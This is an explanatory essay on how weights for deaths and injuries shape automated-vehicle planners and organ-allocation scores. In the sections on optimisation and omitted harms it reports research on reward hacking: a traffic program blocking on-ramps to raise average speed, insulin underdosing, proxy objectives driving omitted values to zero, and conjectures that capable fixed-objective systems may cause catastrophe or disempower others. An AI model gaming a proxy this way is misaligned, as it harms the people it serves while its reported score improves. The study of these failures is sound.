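Weights can change what an optimiser does only when it has more than one option. Goodall (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, points out that a vehicle on a guided track can avoid a collision in only one dimension, and that every aircraft collision is catastrophic. An automated car can predict several possible crashes and select one, so its decisions before some crashes have a moral component.

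If one option causes fewer injuries of every grade than the others, the weights don't affect which option the optimiser chooses. Braking earlier is often such an option, and any metric with positive weights will rank it best.

A designer can sometimes compare two paths using only a ranking of harms, without choosing any weights. Suppose path A injures one person at level 4 and one at level 3, while path B injures two people at level 3. Path B causes more level 3 injuries, but it scores as less harmful under every metric that treats level 4 as worse than level 3. In general, a path scores as less harmful under every metric that treats higher levels as worse if it never causes more injuries at or above a given level than the other path, and causes fewer for at least one level.

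If neither path wins in this way, the designer can calculate the break-even weight and ask whether anyone would defend a weight on the other side of it. For a path that avoids two level 4 injuries but causes 50 extra level 3 injuries, the paths break even when a level 4 injury counts as much as 25 level 3 injuries, and all four metrics in the table score that path as worse. In the original choice, the result depends on the metric for every N from 2 to 15. At 17 or more, an optimiser using any of the four injures the one person. The dispute about weights therefore concerns the middle of the range, although people can also disagree about which weights are plausible enough to define that range.

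### How often real choices depend on the weights

Pickering and Burnham's results allow a rough test. Their car had to hit either the barrier or the pedestrians in 24 cases, which combined three starting speeds, one or two occupants, and one to four pedestrians. If we replace their costs with the plain level numbers 1 to 5 and correct the error in their barrier figures, only one of the 24 choices changes. With two occupants, three pedestrians and a starting speed of 20 m/s, the car hits the pedestrians under the original costs. Under the level numbers it hits the barrier, because the total is 7.4 for the barrier and 10.1 for the pedestrians.

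Such a large change in the weights has so little effect because, at any given speed, both crashes cause injuries of similar severity. In nearly every case, the choice therefore depends on how many people each crash involves. The weights would matter much more in a choice between a gentle collision with several people and a violent one with one person.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores four paths that a car could take near a cyclist by how well each fits the reasons of a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. When the three sets of reasons had equal weight, overtaking through a small gap ranked first and following cautiously ranked last. Following cautiously ranked first when the policymaker's reasons had the most weight, and a third path ranked first when the cyclist's did. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, small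 shifts in the weights changed which path ranked first. The study covers only one traffic scene, though, and it weights people's reasons rather than their injuries.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* covers far more situations, including simulations of real-world scenes. It compares a planner that counts everyone's risk with planners that count only the car's risk or only other people's. Counting everyone's risk significantly changed who bore the risk and also lowered the total. The choice of whose harm to count therefore makes a difference across ordinary traffic. But nobody seems to have published a count of how often changing the relative weights of different injuries would change a car's path on a public road.

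Organ allocation is probably more sensitive to the weights than driving is. In simulations of the UK liver score, changing a single reference year moved many first offers to cancer patients. A list of patients always has someone at the top, whereas a car on an empty road has no harms to trade off. When many patients have close scores, a small change in the formula can change who comes first.

### Why optimisation makes an error worse

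If a government report uses a bad weight, the total is wrong, but the number of injuries stays the same. An optimiser uses the weight to search for actions with good scores, and some actions score well only because of errors in the metric. The harder the optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find those actions.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question, and a proxy scores each one by mixing its true acceptability with an irrelevant feature.

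| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's usual answers, the proxy has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability, which would satisfy most people checking it. The average acceptability is 0.74. A program that always gives the answer with the highest proxy score will choose answer 3, which the model rarely gives and the proxy overrates. Acceptability then falls to 0.4.

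The effect of stronger optimisation depends on what produces the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error. If very high scores mostly reflect very good outcomes, stronger optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common relative to extremely good outcomes, further optimisation becomes useless and can eventually do harm.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) tested the problem in simulations. For each task, they started with a reasonable baseline program and a proxy that correlated with the true objective while that program ran. They then trained a new program to maximise the proxy. The table gives median scores on the true objective (closer to zero is better).

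| Task | Baseline program | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the true objective was to shorten everyone's commute and the proxy was average speed. The program learned to park its cars across the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, so average speed rose, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The program had moved the harm onto people whose delay barely affected the average.

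The insulin program optimised a proxy that prioritised reducing the cost of insulin, while the true objective was the patient's health. At each step, it was only slightly more likely than the baseline to give a little less insulin, but over time these small differences took simulated patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A doctor who checked one dose at a time might not have noticed anything wrong.

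Proxies fail more often in these tasks than they do in general, because earlier researchers had picked most of the tasks as examples of failure. The tasks also show that a flawed proxy can still be useful if the optimiser is restrained. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the insulin program for leading patients into conditions that were rare under the baseline, its score improved to −47.6, better than the baseline and close to the best result.

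### Harms that the objective leaves out

Leaving a harm out of a metric gives it a weight of zero, which is the most extreme error in weighting. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens when a program keeps optimising a fixed objective that omits something people value. In the paper's model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but the program's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep increasing forever.

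If the program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the program could lower one a little more to raise an attribute that counts. Under the main theorem, the program will eventually push people's overall welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

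Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The system maximises only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | Total value |
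|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system increases revenue and engagement a lot while reducing diversity and well-being a little, and total value rises from 16 to 20. After that, the losses outweigh the gains, and total value falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. The system's objective improves steadily throughout, so anyone tracking only that objective would miss the decline.

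The same could happen to a car maker whose safety objective omits neck injuries, but the theorem's assumptions only partly fit road safety. Omitted injuries cannot grow without limit, because the number of road users is limited. Many safety measures also reduce both counted and uncounted harms. Slower driving, for example, prevents both deaths and sprained necks. Li and Okhrin's selfish car, which lowered other people's risk without counting it, shows that an omission can be harmless while easy improvements remain. The danger increases once a designer has used those up and can reduce counted harms further only by accepting more uncounted ones.

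Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions for avoiding the loss. If the program can hold the omitted attributes constant, gains in its objective can be real gains. Or people can update the objective as conditions change, which in the example would mean changing it once all four attributes reached 5.

Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* by assuming that the system partly shares its designers' goals. The system divides limited effort between aspects of quality that its evaluation covers and aspects that it omits. Suppose there is one aspect of each kind, both matter equally, and quality on each rises with the square root of effort. The ideal split is half and half. If the evaluation drives half of the system's behaviour and its designers' real goals drive the other half, the omitted aspect gets 20% of the effort and total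 quality is about 5% below the ideal. If the evaluation drives 90% of the behaviour, the omitted aspect gets 1% and quality is about 23% below the ideal. An omission does more damage the more the evaluation drives the system's behaviour.

Being cautious about the weights does not necessarily protect against a missing harm. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained programs to do well under the worst objective that still correlated with the proxy. In their pandemic task, the proxy left out political cost, which the true objective weighted as heavily as infections. One version of their method, which allowed for any weights on the proxy's features, did well when those were the right features but lost some of its advantage when the test included others. A broader version that assumed no list of features held up much better.

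More capable systems could make such errors worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and a system with suitably limited capability produces valuable results. A planner like the one from Munich has few ways to exploit a bad metric because it only compares sampled paths for the next few seconds, while a system that ran a hospital's admissions for a year would have many more.

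### Do people's unstated weights make them any better?

Human drivers and clinicians also accept some harms to avoid others, and hardly any of them could say how much weight they give each one. Drivers with half a second to react may not weigh the harms. It would be unfair to criticise a program for having debatable weights while assuming that the person it replaces had no weights or had good ones.

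Experiments suggest that people consider the number of victims. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people drive in virtual reality and choose between two lanes with different obstacles, including groups of human figures of various ages and sizes. They concluded that most decisions fitted the aim of minimising overall damage. Pickering and Burnham cite a survey in which 75% of participants wanted a car to take the path with the fewest deaths. That survey offered only life or death as outcomes, so it doesn't show how many broken legs people would accept to prevent one death.

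Software treats similar cases alike, which people often fail to do, so it can do better than a mixed group of drivers if its weights are good and much worse if they are bad. Suppose 1,000 drivers each face the choice between one level 4 injury and five level 3 injuries, and 30% of them injure the five. Measured by the US fractions, the total harm equals about 344 deaths. A fleet programmed with those fractions would always injure the one person, for a total of 266. A fleet programmed with the factorial-squared costs would always injure the five, for a total of 525, also measured by the US fractions.

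Scale has a similar effect, because a national score applies the same priorities to everyone on the list. A surgeon's strange priorities affect only that surgeon's patients, and colleagues may notice and object. People who use a national score may have less power to depart from it when a result looks absurd, as it did when cancer seemed to lengthen liver patients' lives.

The strongest argument for software is that people can inspect it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested published reward functions by calculating how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre, loses 150 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. This reward would favour driving as long as the car crashed less than once every 15 kilometres on average.

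For seven of the nine reward functions tested, a trip that ended in a crash halfway scored higher than not setting off. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, and researchers sometimes keep crash penalties low so that a program doesn't learn to stay still. They could instead raise the penalty as the program's driving improves. A few lines of arithmetic revealed the problem before any of these programs drove on a road, and human drivers can't be tested this way.

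Inspecting a metric requires access to it and a standard to check it against. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the simplest driving rewards use a single hand-set collision penalty, so a near miss scores the same as a safe drive. It also found no standard definition of safety that designers of such rewards could apply. Outsiders can't run the test on a robotaxi whose weights are secret. Sarah Meredith, a liver patient, could at least change the age in a web calculator and see the score change. Patients can't do that with the judgment of doctors who allocate livers outside the scored scheme.

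## Who should set the weights, and can a system avoid relying on one set?

A patient can change the age in a web calculator to see how it affects the result, but has no say in how much weight age should get. Expert panels, the public, patients, regulators and manufacturers all have some claim to decide that, but they differ in what they know and whom they answer to.

Experts know most about injuries. The four physicians whose ratings underlie the US injury fractions could judge how long a crushed leg limits walking, but nobody learns in medical training how many crushed legs are as bad as a death. Moral philosophers have thought more about such comparisons, but they disagree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add that ethical theories rest partly on the intuitions of a small and unusual group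 of people. A policymaker could also pick the expert who already agrees with them.

People who live with a condition know how it affects daily life, which the public often misjudges. But they adapt to the condition, which makes their ratings harder to interpret, and they are less able to compare it with other people's conditions. The public knows less about injuries, but it has a strong claim to help set priorities because it faces the risks on the road and pays for much of the health care.

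Regulators can act for the public and answer to it. The US Environmental Protection Agency dropped its lower value for older people's deaths after a campaign, but such a campaign could not have changed a number inside a company's software. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on what a car should consider, but leaves the final decision on what counts to the legislator.

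Manufacturers have the weakest claim to set the weights because they have to please customers, even though they know what their sensors can detect and which manoeuvres a car can make. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of people wanted cars to save the most lives in a crash. But when respondents rated their willingness to buy on a scale that ran to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them and their families. A company that followed its customers' preferences, or let each owner choose the weights, would shift risk onto people outside the car.

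It seems sensible for clinicians and patients to describe what each injury does, and for a regulator to set the weights after finding out what the public thinks. For the regulator's part, Savulescu and colleagues propose that policymakers look for a position that fits both survey results and defensible ethical principles. They give public attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people seem likely to disagree about whether a death should count as five serious injuries or ten, but not about whether ethnicity should affect the count.

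### The Moral Machine and its critics

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to ask the public, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Visitors to its website, from 233 countries and territories, made 39.61 million decisions about whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Their strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, a preference that conflicts with the German rule on personal features. Because visitors chose only between deaths, a designer can't use their answers to work out how many injuries equal one death.

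The question format also shaped the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made some people choose between killing men and killing women, and 87.7% saved the women. When others could also choose to treat both groups equally, an option the original site did not offer, 97.9% chose it.

Even an accurate survey can record an unjust preference. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people with higher social status or a healthy weight. The site didn't ask about ethnicity, but Savulescu and colleagues note that smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race, class or disability. John Harris, the critic of QALYs, called the experiment "useless". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes preferences as facts about people and questions whether adding them up can show what is right. Savulescu and colleagues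 answer that an intuition shared across many cultures is some evidence for a moral view, unless prejudice explains it.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used data from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a system that estimates each person's weights and averages them into one set. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show that such averaging gives a minority less than its share of influence. Their simplified model has two groups, each of whose members all share the same weights. Their formulas imply that a 30% minority gets its preferred outcome in about 28% of disputes if the groups disagree about a third of all choices, but in only about 13% if they disagree about five in six.

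The model assumes that people answer honestly. If each group instead reports the weights that serve it best, sometimes no stable outcome exists, and when one does, the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues discuss using medians, which are harder to manipulate than averages. Suppose three people think one death is as bad as 5, 10 and 100 serious injuries respectively. The average is about 38 and the median is 10. If the third person answered 1,000 instead, the average would rise to about 338 but the median would stay at 10.

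### A survey that produced weights

Before considering weights, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues asked which considerations matter at all. They recruited 100 people aged 18 to 34 on a university campus and described traffic scenes to them, some critical, with lives at risk, and others ordinary. Participants rated how relevant each consideration was from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The table gives some of the average scores.

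| Consideration | Critical scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

These scores don't measure how much of one harm a person would accept to prevent another. Someone can rate both physical harm and damage to the car as highly relevant and still accept any amount of damage to the car to prevent one broken arm. Participants also suggested additions to the list, and Gros and colleagues added environmental harm and energy efficiency.

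In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) got weights by having 89 people, 78% of them students, choose between outcomes described by six attributes. Each person saw 24 pairs and could reject both outcomes in a pair. The researchers again recruited on a campus, and they describe the results as Dutch preferences. After removing two people who failed the attention checks, they fitted a logit model, which finds the weights that best explain the choices. An outcome's score is the sum of its weights, and people are more likely to choose the outcome with the higher score.

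The researchers fitted one set of weights to choices involving severe injuries or deaths and another to choices involving minor injuries or none. A dash in the table marks an outcome that people never saw in that kind of choice.

| Feature of the outcome | Severe injury or death | Minor injury or none |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | – | 1.09 |
| Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| Severe injury | 0.46 | – |
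| Death | −0.70 | – |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim bears no responsibility | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Victim has lived only a little of their life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car seriously breaks the law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Every outcome in those choices involved a severe injury or a death, so only the gap between the two weights is meaningful, and the positive weight for severe injury doesn't mean that people liked it. The gap is 1.15, which implies that, under the model, about 76% of people would choose the severe injury over the death if the two outcomes were otherwise identical.

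Age can outweigh that gap. In the choices with severe harm, a victim who had lived part of their life had a weight of −1.77 relative to someone who had lived a full life. A severe injury to the younger person therefore scores 0.46 − 1.77 = −1.31, while the older person's death scores −0.70. A car that followed these weights would kill the older person to spare the younger one a severe injury. The estimate's margin of error includes values that would reverse this choice, but at least one participant reasoned similarly, preferring the death of someone over 80 to a child's lifelong trauma.

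Participants didn't endorse such a large role for age when the researchers asked them directly. All of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, but only 10% said the same of fair innings, and 12% said a car should never consider it. A designer would have to decide whether to base the weights on people's choices or on their stated views.

The survey leaves out the exchange rate that road-safety engineers argue about most. No choice set a minor injury against a severe one, because the researchers expected people to avoid the severe injury whatever else was at stake, which would have hidden their other priorities. The 1.12 gap between no injury and a minor one can't be compared with the almost identical gap between a severe injury and a death, because the two sets of weights come from separate models, and each model's scale depends on how consistently people answered. The number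 of victims wasn't one of the six attributes either, so the weights can't be used to calculate how many severe injuries equal a death.

The researchers filled this gap with a rule. Their combined function always selects an outcome with minor or no injuries over one with a severe injury or death, and it uses the weights only to compare outcomes within the same category. A small pilot study suggested the rule, but the main survey couldn't test it. The rule is plausible when comparing one minor injury with one severe injury, but much less so when comparing a hundred neck injuries, a dozen of which may never heal, with one broken thigh that will.

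The model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between two outcomes, where guessing would get 50%. That figure is for a simpler version with about 14 weights in each half, which the researchers made by removing overlapping attributes. Agreement between participants was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reasonably call the study a demonstration of feasibility and attribute the low agreement to real differences in values, which a single average set of weights hides.

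One proposal is to revise the weights repeatedly by showing people what a car would do and why, then asking whether they accept it. The format of the presentation will matter. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) reports that immersive formats such as 3D video lead people to focus more on outcomes than text does.

### Strict priorities and limits on risk

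If people disagree this much about the weights, designers might prefer a system that doesn't need a single set. One option is to rank the harms and never accept more of a higher-ranked harm to reduce a lower-ranked one. The program compares two actions on deaths first, on serious injuries only if the deaths are equal, and on minor injuries only if both are equal. Many people accept such an order for some comparisons. Germany's ethics commission, for example, put human life above animal life.

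The drawback is that a tiny difference in the top-ranked harm overrides any difference in the harms ranked below it. If one action causes 9 deaths and 10,000 serious injuries per billion trips, and another causes 10 deaths and 100 serious injuries, the program picks the first. Estimated risks of death are almost never exactly equal, so the program would hardly ever consider injuries.

A designer could tell the program to ignore small differences in deaths, such as one death per billion trips, but that can make its choices inconsistent.

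| Path | Deaths per billion trips | Serious injuries per billion trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 300 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 3 | 100 |

The program ranks B above A, because it ignores the extra death and B causes fewer injuries. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C, because a difference of two deaths is too large to ignore. So no path is best, and the program's choice would depend on which two it compared first.

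A system can also limit the risk to each person, as the Munich planner does. A limit protects individuals from bearing a large risk for other people's convenience, which minimising a sum can't guarantee.

A limit on each person's risk can increase the total risk. Suppose the limit is a 10-in-a-million chance of serious injury. One path gives a cyclist a risk of 11 in a million and endangers nobody else. Another gives the cyclist a risk of 9 in a million and twenty other people 5 in a million each. The limit rules out the first path, so the program takes the second, and the total risk is 109 in a million instead of 11. Somebody must also choose the limit, decide which injuries it covers, and decide what the program does when every path exceeds it.

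### Leaving the choice to a person, or to a range of weights

A system can also calculate the options and let a person choose. Suppose a company is comparing four settings for its robotaxis, with these results each year.

| Setting | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 200 |
| X | 12 | 150 |
| Y | 15 | 130 |
| Z | 14 | 180 |

The program first removes Z, which is worse than X on both harms. The remaining settings form a trade-off curve, where reducing one harm increases the other, and a regulator picks a setting from it. The liver working group did something similar when it compared simulated versions of its score and chose one.

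The regulator still applies a weight, even without naming it. By choosing X over W, the regulator accepts two more deaths to prevent 50 serious injuries, which implies that a death counts as at most 25 serious injuries. Choosing X over Y implies that a death counts as at least about 6.7. The curve improves on picking a number in the abstract because people can see what each weight would lead to before they commit to one. But a person needs time to study the curve, so the method suits fleet settings and transplant policies, not a car with half a second to swerve. A curve for ten harms instead of two would also be very hard to read.

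When nobody has time to choose, a program can act only if the same action scores best across a whole range of weights. The designer picks the range, and the program scores every action at both ends. The difference between two actions' scores changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so an action that scores best at both ends also scores best everywhere between them. With several uncertain weights, the program has to check every combination of their highest and lowest values.

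For the US injury fractions, Spicer and Miller's alternative quality weights made one death equivalent to between 6 and 13.5 serious injuries. A program using that range would prevent one death rather than six or fewer serious injuries, and would prevent 14 or more serious injuries rather than one death. For 7 to 13 injuries, the range doesn't settle the choice, so the program needs a fallback, such as braking or asking someone. A wider range leaves more cases to the fallback, while a narrower one brings back the original dispute over the weights. A range can also exclude a plausible value, as the published interval for the GBD's 2010 spinal injury weight did.

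How often a program would need the fallback depends on how close its options are. In the overtaking scene in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, small shifts in the weights changed the chosen path, so weights within even a narrow range would sometimes select different paths. Designers can test whole decision rules in the same way. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes software that can apply several rules, meant to suit different moral positions. Running one scene under all of them would show which decisions are safe to automate and which depend on the moral position.

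### Keeping the objective uncertain

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley went further and argued that high-stakes systems should not have a fixed objective function at all. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), he starts from proofs in population ethics that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy several principles that most people accept. One of these proofs, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, compares populations of different sizes. With invented numbers for how well people's lives go, it runs as follows:

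1. Everyone in a small population has a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them all to 101, and add a huge number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone from step 1 is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Give everyone in the enlarged population a welfare of 2 instead. If the added group was large enough, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
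4. Raise everyone to 3. This is clearly better.

The huge population in step 4 must therefore be better than the small one in step 1. But most people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Together these principles produce a cycle, so any complete ranking must violate at least one of them. Eckersley argues that this applies to QALYs and the VSL, and to any AI system that maximises them.

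One of his two proposed solutions is for the system to use a partial order, in which it may judge one outcome better than, worse than or equal to another, or impossible to compare with it. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it.

Alternatively, the system can give a probability that each outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the principles in the circle, so with n principles, the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken, which is at least 25% for the four-step circle above. The system could then take the action most likely to be best if it leads the second-best by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

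The rule a program uses to act on uncertain weights matters as much as the uncertainty itself. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to a death equalling 5 serious injuries or 15, and must choose between preventing one death and preventing nine serious injuries. If it averages the two rates, a death equals 10 injuries, so it prevents the death. If it averages the value of an injury instead, using one-fifth and one-fifteenth of a death, nine injuries equal 1.2 deaths, so it prevents the injuries. Both calculations reduce the uncertainty to one fixed weight, which depends on whether harm is measured in injuries or deaths. Under Eckersley's rule, the program would request guidance because the two rates are equally likely and favour different choices.

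Eckersley considers several replies. One is that a system could learn its objective from people instead of having it written down. He answers that if the result is a complete ranking, it must still break one of the principles, and that people's own choices contain the same conflict. Some philosophers give another reply, which is to accept an unwelcome conclusion, such as that the huge population is better. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into a system while there is so much disagreement.

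Eckersley answers the objection that today's systems make only small decisions by arguing that the same tensions already appear in bureaucracies and decision-support tools. His answer is weaker for the systems discussed here, because Arrhenius's proof concerns who will exist, while a planner or a liver score mostly compares harms to people who already do. A weighted sum of injuries can rank those harms without producing this particular cycle. Eckersley also thinks that debates about self-driving cars have given trolley problems too much attention, and that medical allocation is a better example.

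The puzzle about rescuing and curing disabled people applies to medical allocation. No ranking can satisfy all three beliefs behind the puzzle, so by Eckersley's bound, a system must treat at least one of them as having at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

A harder objection is that uncertainty doesn't remove the need to act. If a hospital can't decide who should get a donor liver, the organ soon becomes useless, so doing nothing is the worst option for everyone. A self-driving car that broke ties at random and recalculated many times a second could swing between two paths and end up on neither. Eckersley admits that none of the fallbacks is ideal. His approach works best where a competent person is available with time to decide, and that person then uses their own weights to settle the hard cases.

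He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower other agents, while those uncertain of their objectives mostly won't.

### What a published record should contain

With all of these methods, somebody still has to choose a weight, a limit, a range or a fallback. Publishing the choice lets other people check it. A useful record of a harm metric would have at least five entries, which the table shows for two metrics.

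| Entry | US transport injury fractions | Munich planner's harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Physicians' ratings from 1983 and published quality weights | US police crash reports |
| Intended use | Comparing the benefits and costs of transport rules | Comparing a car's possible paths |
| Exchange rates | A death equals 9.5 serious or 333 minor injuries | A death equals one serious injury |
| Omitted harms | Usually all but a person's worst injury | Minor and moderate injuries, property damage |
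| Sensitivity tests | 6 to 13.5 serious injuries per death with other quality weights | Three planners, all scored with the same harm curve |

The record should also let readers undo a choice. Schroeder distinguishes values that a reader can adjust afterwards from values that are fixed once the total is calculated. Arnesen and Kapiriri found it fairly easy to recalculate the GBD's results with different age weights and discount rates, but they lacked the detailed data to vary life expectancy. For a car, this means publishing predicted deaths and injuries at each grade separately, since nobody can recover them from a single harm score.

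Disclosure has limits. Schroeder counts more than a dozen value choices in DALYs and thinks an online tool that let users change all of them would be hopelessly complicated. Most decision-makers will look only at the main result, so whoever picks the default weights has a lot of influence, even if an appendix lists many alternatives.

It is less clear whether any law or standard in force in 2026 requires such a record. The closest candidate is probably the EU's AI Act of 2024. For high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, it requires developers to document what a system is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter. That covers part of the entry on exchange rates. But the documents are for regulators rather than the public, and cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk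 systems, originally due to apply from August 2026. Even where the duties apply, a developer might satisfy them by writing that a program minimises expected harm, without stating how many injuries it counts as equal to a death.
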